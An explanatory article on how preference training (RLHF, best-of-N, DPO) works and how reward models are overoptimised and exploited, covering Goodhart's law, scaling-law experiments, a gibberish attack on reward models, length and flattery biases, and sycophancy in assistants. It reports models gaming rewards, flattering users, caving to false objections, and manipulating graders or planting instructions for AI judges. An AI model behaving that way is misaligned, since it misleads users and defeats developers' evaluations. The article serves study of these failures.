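# Reward hacking in RLHF, and whether rater preferences could be steered toward commercial outcomes

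## How does preference training work, and what is reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted approval. Developers use RLHF because initial training teaches a model only to predict the next word of web pages, which is a different task from answering a question well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others with popularising today's method, and lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained with it.

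Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so preference training optimises a substitute, the predicted approval of a particular group of raters paid by the developer to compare or score answers. The prediction may not match what the raters would approve of, or it may match while the raters themselves favour answers that don't serve the user. Telling these two problems apart requires knowing the procedure in some detail.

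### From one prompt to a trained model

A user might ask, "My four-year-old laptop has become slow. Should I replace it?" Answer A suggests clearing the disk and adding memory before buying a new one. Answer B says yes and names two current laptops.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. For the laptop question, a rater might write what a knowledgeable friend would reply. The resulting model can produce either A or B in decent prose, and has no particular tendency to favour either.

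Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a rater ranks them. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. Each comparison shows which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Raters also often disagree; OpenAI's agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

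A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. OpenAI made its reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, and used one with 6 billion parameters even to train a language model of 175 billion. To get from "A beat B" to a number, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

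P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

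Developers fit the reward model by minimising this loss:

loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the answer the rater passed over, θ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, and E is an average over all the recorded comparisons. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the rater chose B, it contributes 1.31, and training shifts θ to narrow or reverse the gap. The formula has no term for laptops, prices or truth, so the raters' choices are its only evidence of which answer is better.

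In the last stage the language model, now under the name of "policy", answers fresh prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, without any human labels. Every judgment at this point comes from the reward model. The objective is:

maximise E[ r_θ(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π_φ ‖ π_ref )

π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters φ, gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model. The average E now runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those answers, of log(π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov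 and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

Mathematically, the best policy under this objective is known exactly:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

It's worth putting the laptop numbers in. Say the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A leads by one point because 73% of raters prefer it. With β = 1 the optimal policy picks A over B 73% of the time, which simply reproduces the split among the raters. With β = 0.1 the odds become about 22,000 to one. A moderate lean in the labels has turned into a near-certainty in the answers, and an engineering setting decided how far it went. (Real training only approximates this optimum, so the figures show the direction of the effect and not its size in any product.)

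After this training, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that raters preferred to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the training had fitted the model to the stated preferences of one group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### Best-of-N sampling and DPO

A developer can use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI did this for its question-answering system in *WebGPT* (2021) with 4, 16 or 64 answers, which required extra computation for every question. If the model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and A scores higher, a best-of-four system returns B only when all four answers are B, which happens one time in sixteen. *Theoretical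 Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves two general limits. The selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, an expression that earlier papers had treated as its exact value. For N = 64 that is about 3.2, so even strong selection moves the model a bounded distance. But best-of-N still optimises against a fallible score, and in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) accuracy on a set of mathematics problems first rises with N and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that best-of-N becomes equivalent, in the limit, to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint.

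Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains goes straight into the reward-model loss:

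loss(φ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_φ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_φ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning method. It is simpler but uses the same comparisons, so if raters favor one kind of answer, DPO directly makes that kind more probable.

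### How much of today's training this covers

Human comparisons are now only one source of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI feedback, in which another language model compares the responses, and verifiable rewards, in which a program runs the code or checks the sum. All three are stand-ins for the quality they are meant to measure. An AI judge has blind spots and stylistic habits, and a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

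Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. NVIDIA has released the largest recent human preference datasets. Collecting this data is expensive (his example of a smaller contract is about $500,000), and companies use outside vendors, whose contracts often forbid publication. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, he adds that whether or not a company publishes the written specification it gives its raters, the link from specification to data to model behaviour remains largely unaudited.

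Not every answer from a 2026 model, then, is the product of paid raters. But the lecture also indicates that training still relies on preferences where no right answer exists, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Whether to replace a slow laptop is another such question. A person's or an AI judge's preference has to settle it, because a program can't test whether this user should spend the money the way it can test a piece of code.

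### Reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" entered AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, and can therefore earn it by closing its eyes. If the robot earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. In a third version, a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. Economists know this last pattern as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warned that a learned reward function would be open to the same problem, because a function over a very large space may have absurdly high values somewhere, and optimisation searches for high values.

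Broadly, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, in ways that do not serve the true objective, which is what the designers wanted the score to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates gaming, where the reward function wrongly gives bad behaviour a high score, from tampering, where the system interferes with how the score is produced. For example, a chatbot is gaming its reward if it pads its answers because padding scores well.

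Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if some switch of policy improves the proxy and worsens the real thing. Their example is again a robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point when clean. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no such switch exists, and the omission is harmless. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by the proxy (1 against 0) and loses in truth (1 against 2).

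So an incomplete proxy can be safe. But Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose with probabilities as language models do, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant and hence useless. By their definition, every reward model worth training is hackable. The paper itself calls this definition conservative, since it requires only that a harmful switch between policies exist, not that training would ever make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to practice, under which hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. Work on language models uses the term more loosely still. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement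 Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies it whenever the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or drops.

### Exploited errors and tilted labels

Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap", the true value of an answer minus its proxy score. Casper and colleagues, who sort the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise, have a further quantity in their notation that sits between those two: the reward function that the human evaluator's own choices express. Put it in the middle, on a common scale, and the gap splits:

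true value − model's score = (true value − raters' value) + (raters' value − model's score)

The last bracket is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' judgments. Suppose that in the comparison data the more careful laptop answers happened to be formatted as lists with headings. The reward model gives points for headings, so the policy learns to raise its score by adding them to answers with no substance. Raters who are shown these answers reject them, because they never wanted headings for their own sake.

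The other problem is bias in the labels. Suppose the raters tend to choose B, the answer that says to buy, perhaps because it sounds more decisive or because their instructions reward concrete product suggestions. The reward model learns this preference correctly, and the policy starts sending people who only needed a memory module to the shops. The same raters would approve of these answers. A better reward model would not help, because it would copy the bias more exactly.

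Ordinary quality checks are good at finding a reward model's errors but poor at detecting a bias that all the raters share. OpenAI, for instance, divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. This is decent evidence that the models had learned more than individual raters' quirks, but it can't rule out a bias common to all five groups.

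The company's incentives also differ. When a policy exploits errors, the company gets a product that its own raters dislike, so it has every reason to fix it. But if the model tilts toward B and the company earns money when users buy laptops, its managers could be content with the same model. If the designers wanted those sales, the tilt would not strictly count as reward hacking, which is defined relative to what the designers wanted. The user would still be worse off. Whether any company has wanted this, or has used raters to get it, is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

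Preference labels can also be skewed without anyone having a motive to skew them. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand whose evaluators used flat images to judge its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. The evaluators accurately reported what they saw, but their labels were wrong in a consistent direction, and nobody involved stood to gain from the error.

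## Why does a learned reward model fail when a model is optimised against it?

A reward model can predict raters' choices well on the answers they compared and still give bad results when training maximises its score. One reason is that raters can compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 texts of 100 words, while OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT covered 33,000 prompts. To score almost anything the policy might write, the reward model must therefore extrapolate from answers that may look quite different.

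The reward model extrapolates from whichever features separated chosen answers from rejected ones. In the earlier laptop comparisons, the more careful answers happened to have headings. The reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognise careful advice or by adding points for headings, which is easier. The two rules rank ordinary answers nearly the same way, so a test on held-out comparisons can't show which one the model learned.

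Training then changes the answers. Many current algorithms draw several answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score to get its advantage. The update makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the bonus for headings lifts the score of the worst answer in a group above the average, that answer's advantage turns from negative to positive, and the update makes a bad answer more common. Ono and colleagues place the failure at this step, though they assume, and do not prove, that flipped signs like this one often cause reward hacking. After thousands of such updates, the policy writes answers that are little more than headings. No rater ever compared answers like these, and headings no longer indicate careful advice.

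Random errors in the reward model also do harm. An answer can score highest in a large batch because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. The top-scoring answers are therefore overrated on average, and searching over more answers turns up more extreme overratings.

In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too, because it has become better at earning the reward, and the problem is what the reward measures.

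### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the effect with people would cost too much, because they would have to judge the policy's answers repeatedly during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers called this the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

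One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single draw, the policy rambled about mussels. The best of 10 answers, as scored by a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Results for individual prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. The pothole's score is also a reminder that the gold model is "true" only because the experiment treats it that way.

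Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the averages. They measure how far the policy has moved by d = √KL, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − c·log d)

R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The coefficient a (α in the paper) describes the early gain, and c (β in the paper) describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both coefficients vary with the method and the reward model.

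Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives its peak for each method. For best-of-N, a − 2c·d = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) with a height of a²/(4c) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, a − c·log d − c = 0, so it peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1) with a height of c·e^(a/c − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For N = 16, the formula KL = log N − (N−1)/N gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, and d is about 1.35. If a proxy peaked there, a/c would be 2.71, and best-of-N would have lost all its gains by about 4,200 answers per prompt.

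Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and they accept that it probably fails near the origin. Lambert puts the KL distance used by reinforcement learning at about ten times that of best-of-N for a curve of the same shape. A developer therefore can't judge how overoptimised a policy is from its KL value without knowing which method was used.

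For both methods, c fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while one pass over 8,000 was clearly better. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly identical.

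Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at any given distance from the initial policy, but the same gold score. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same gold-score curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

These results cover only one of the two problems in preference training. The gold model both labels the training data and scores the final results, so the experiment measures the proxy's errors in predicting the labeller but not the labeller's own errors. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If a larger proxy had copied one of the gold model's biases more exactly, that would have counted as an improvement.

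### What later work confirmed and revised

Later work has also found this rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reuses the gold-model setup and explains that the gold model should be much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates this. The literature review in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the same pattern with DPO and similar methods.

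Anthropic has a version that uses human labels. Lambert describes how the company split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one of them and scored it with both. If the policy exploits quirks of the first model, the second should score it lower than the first does. Like OpenAI's test on held-out raters, though, this can't reveal a preference that all the raters share.

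Gao and colleagues also predicted what happens if a developer keeps collecting new labels. If the developer splits a total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, and if a and c stay the same, the rounds add up to d(a − c·log d + c·log k), an improvement of c·d·log k over a single round. They expected the formula to stop holding at some value of k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from one round to the next, but that the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated overoptimisation.

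The largest revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The proof treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons give information only about the answers in them, and M comparisons contain at most 2M answers. The best of 2M normal draws is no more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so no optimiser can gain more than that from the data, however far it moves. A second argument caps the gain at σ√(2K), however much data there is. The lower cap applies.

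To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy can't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M. The pattern still held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

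If the rule is right, labels have steeply diminishing returns. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL, since the natural log of 10 is 2.3. Taken literally, the rule implies that doubling the gain allowed by 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons (1,000 to the fourth power). Aouad and colleagues tested the rule only with machine-generated labels, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

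### The four forms of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2018, and Gao and colleagues used the division to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone: the tallest candidates will be good on average, though not as good as their height suggests. In RLHF, a reward model might score some laptop answers too high for no reason other than chance patterns in its training data. If true value and error are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, an answer with score s has an expected true value of

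s · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of any high score reflects real quality. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. This noise makes answers improve more slowly than their scores, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else was affecting their results.

They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where proxy and quality were related. In their example, length can correlate with quality throughout the training data but not in the much longer answers an optimised policy writes. If so, c measures how badly the reward model extrapolates, which would explain why c shrinks as reward models grow. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because typical outputs show no sign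 of them.

In causal Goodhart, the feature that the reward model scores and the quality it is meant to measure share a common cause, so adding the feature does not improve the quality. Knowledgeable writers tend to use exact technical terms, for example, so a reward model may learn to score those terms highly. A policy that adds "NVMe" and "thermal throttling" to its answer about a laptop then scores higher, though the answer is no better informed. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their curves.

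In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), adversarial Goodhart requires someone who sets out to game the measure. In RLHF, that would be a policy that manipulates its evaluator, for instance by planting an instruction in its answer for an AI judge to award full marks. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies, and cautioned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models became capable of them. Lambert now describes models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools in large-scale reinforcement learning instead of solving the task. It is hard to tell from the score whether this is deliberate manipulation or ordinary trial and error.

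### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy where its reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this can work depends on how common extreme errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies can score arbitrarily high with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though their answers are on average no better than the starting policy's.

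Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. If the policy changes so that 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000, the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15, less than the 0.19 for best-of-two sampling. If instead only one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average score still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so their average quality is about the same.

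If the chance of a large error is instead e^(−t), which counts as light-tailed, both changes require about 10 units of KL, roughly the same as best-of-60,000. The penalty now works because extreme errors are so rare that favouring them greatly increases the KL divergence. For light-tailed errors that are also independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

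*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar dividing line in a model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is weak when the errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous plot for random text. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have required over 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. Their search did not cover every possible sequence, and they note that a policy trained with a KL penalty will not necessarily reach a catastrophic solution even where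 one exists.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't produce overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality. They give an example of a reward model that makes large errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to overrated middling answers, so in the limit optimisation doesn't improve quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, and it matters because a developer who checks only the tails would miss errors that depend on quality.

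### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for extreme errors in reward models. Their main target was an open model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. In their attack, a language model writes an ordinary answer, and a fixed table then swaps each of its tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for another, which turns the answer into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and the language model is trained with that score as its reward. The attacker needs no access to the reward model's inner workings.

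Before training, the scrambled answers scored −18.15 on average. After it they scored +43.78, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. All 800 test answers beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. One of them, written in reply to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, consisted of programming terms and scraps of several languages, and scored 43.75. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat the reference, so the reward model does not simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The high scores belong to particular patterns that only optimisation found. A second reward model, built on a different base model, had the same weakness, with success rates of 93% to 98%. (The paper's literature review reports Gao and colleagues as finding that larger reward models and more data make overoptimisation worse. They found the opposite.)

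The result shows that a reward model can top RewardBench 2, which measures how well it ranks plausible answers, and still be wildly wrong about text that any reader would reject at a glance. It does not mean that ordinary RLHF ends in gibberish, because the attack used no KL penalty and the token swap let the search reach texts that a normal policy would almost never write. It also does not show that the errors are heavy-tailed, since that depends on how probable such texts are under the starting policy as well as on how they score. Milder versions of the failure have appeared in actual training. Lambert lists among the signs of an overoptimised model an answer that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over.

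### Does "proxy compression" explain more?

Wang and colleagues propose a general account of such failures, the proxy compression hypothesis. The true value of an answer depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a simpler measure, and so gives the same score to answers that differ in value. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive equal marks. Optimisation pushes the policy into these blind spots, which may become permanent as the policy and evaluator adapt to each other. The survey sorts the resulting exploits by target: surface features, faked reasoning, the evaluator itself, and the surrounding tests and tools.

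Much of this restates Goodhart's law, and Wang and colleagues present the dynamic as an instance of it. Compression adds less to the explanation than it seems to, because in their notation the true value is also a single number computed from many features, so it too gives many different answers the same score. The harm comes when the evaluator ranks answers differently from the true objective, which is an error in the proxy. Equal scores also can't explain the gibberish, because the reward model scored it far above good answers.

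The hypothesis goes beyond Goodhart's law by making a claim about effort. If a fabricated argument and a valid proof earn the same score, optimisation favours the fabrication only if it is easier to produce, and Wang and colleagues hold that it usually is. This would predict more hacking on tasks where honest work is hard, which experimenters could check by varying the difficulty while keeping the evaluator the same.

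Its other additions fit the existing evidence less well. Wang and colleagues expect evaluators and policies to settle on shared blind spots, but repeated rounds of RLHF with new labels reduced overoptimisation, at least until the improvement levelled off. They also use the hypothesis to explain why hacking gets worse as models get more capable. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect between their two policies, though two sizes of a 2020 model family are weak evidence about today's systems. The survey's four targets are a useful catalogue of exploits, but the hypothesis includes no way to measure compression, so it can't be used to predict when a given reward model will start to fail, as a and c can for best-of-N sampling.

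## Which exploits have been found in preference-trained language models?

Researchers have documented language models that gain approval by writing more, by agreeing with the user and by arguing persuasively for wrong answers. Companies have also selected and tuned models to win public votes. Some of these exploits take advantage of errors in the reward model. Others take advantage of human judges, who approve answers they would reject with more time or knowledge. Distinguishing the two requires showing the high-scoring answers to people and checking independently whether the answers are good, and few experiments do both.

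### Length and format

RLHF tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward this explains. They trained research models based on 7-billion-parameter Llama on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of WebGPT answers, technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues in which a language model was told to be unhelpful when writing one of the replies. On the WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

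"A Long Way to Go" separated out the effect of length by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the average reward rose within each bucket. On the WebGPT questions, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. A second experiment dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. Judges preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's about as often as they preferred a normally trained policy's.

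| Comparisons | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Synthetic dialogue | 63.1% | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour longer answers. The 2% figure is also fragile because the trained and untrained models' answers to the WebGPT questions overlapped little in length. It rose to 15% with a KL penalty three times as strong.

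Some readers do prefer longer answers, often with good reason. The bucket method counts any improvement that takes extra words as an effect of length. If a policy learns to mention a second possible cause of the slow laptop and how to check for it, the answer moves to a longer bucket and the method attributes the improvement to length.

The length-only experiment gives this reply some support. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on the WebGPT questions, although those answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy trained on length. Training on length without a KL penalty also did worse than training with one, winning 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to write longer answers by being more descriptive. If so, some of the extra length was useful.

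But the reward model relied on length more heavily than readers' tastes can explain. People chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. The reward model gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When it scored one much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, and most of its confident mistakes also favored the longer answer. On Stack Exchange, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. Balancing the synthetic dialogues in the same way produced a policy that won only 44% of the time, so the result varies with the task.

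*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of four open reward models with those of people. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrite it again without the exaggeration, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority choice as the human preference.

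The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. A policy that learned to write vaguely to raise its score from these models would be exploiting an error, because people would often choose the specific answer.

The reward models and people mostly agreed about lists. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. A policy that turns everything into bullet points is therefore giving people what they choose. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data and found that when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this slight preference in the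 labels into a much stronger one than people showed in the controlled pairs.

Overall, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose flattery about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. This is a concern for developers who replace human comparisons with AI feedback.

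The majority of three used in this experiment is a noisy standard. The long answers were also padded on purpose, so people's reactions to them are weak evidence of how they would react to longer answers with more content. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policy against these reward models, so they did not test whether a policy would exploit the errors they found. Singhal and colleagues did observe policies exploiting such an error.

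### Sycophancy

The best-known evidence on sycophancy comes from deployed products. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat. All the authors were at Anthropic, which made the two Claude models.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that AI assistants commented more positively on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after this kind of objection. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with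 Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet if asked.

To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

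P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

where φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. This is Bradley-Terry with a score that anyone can read. It predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

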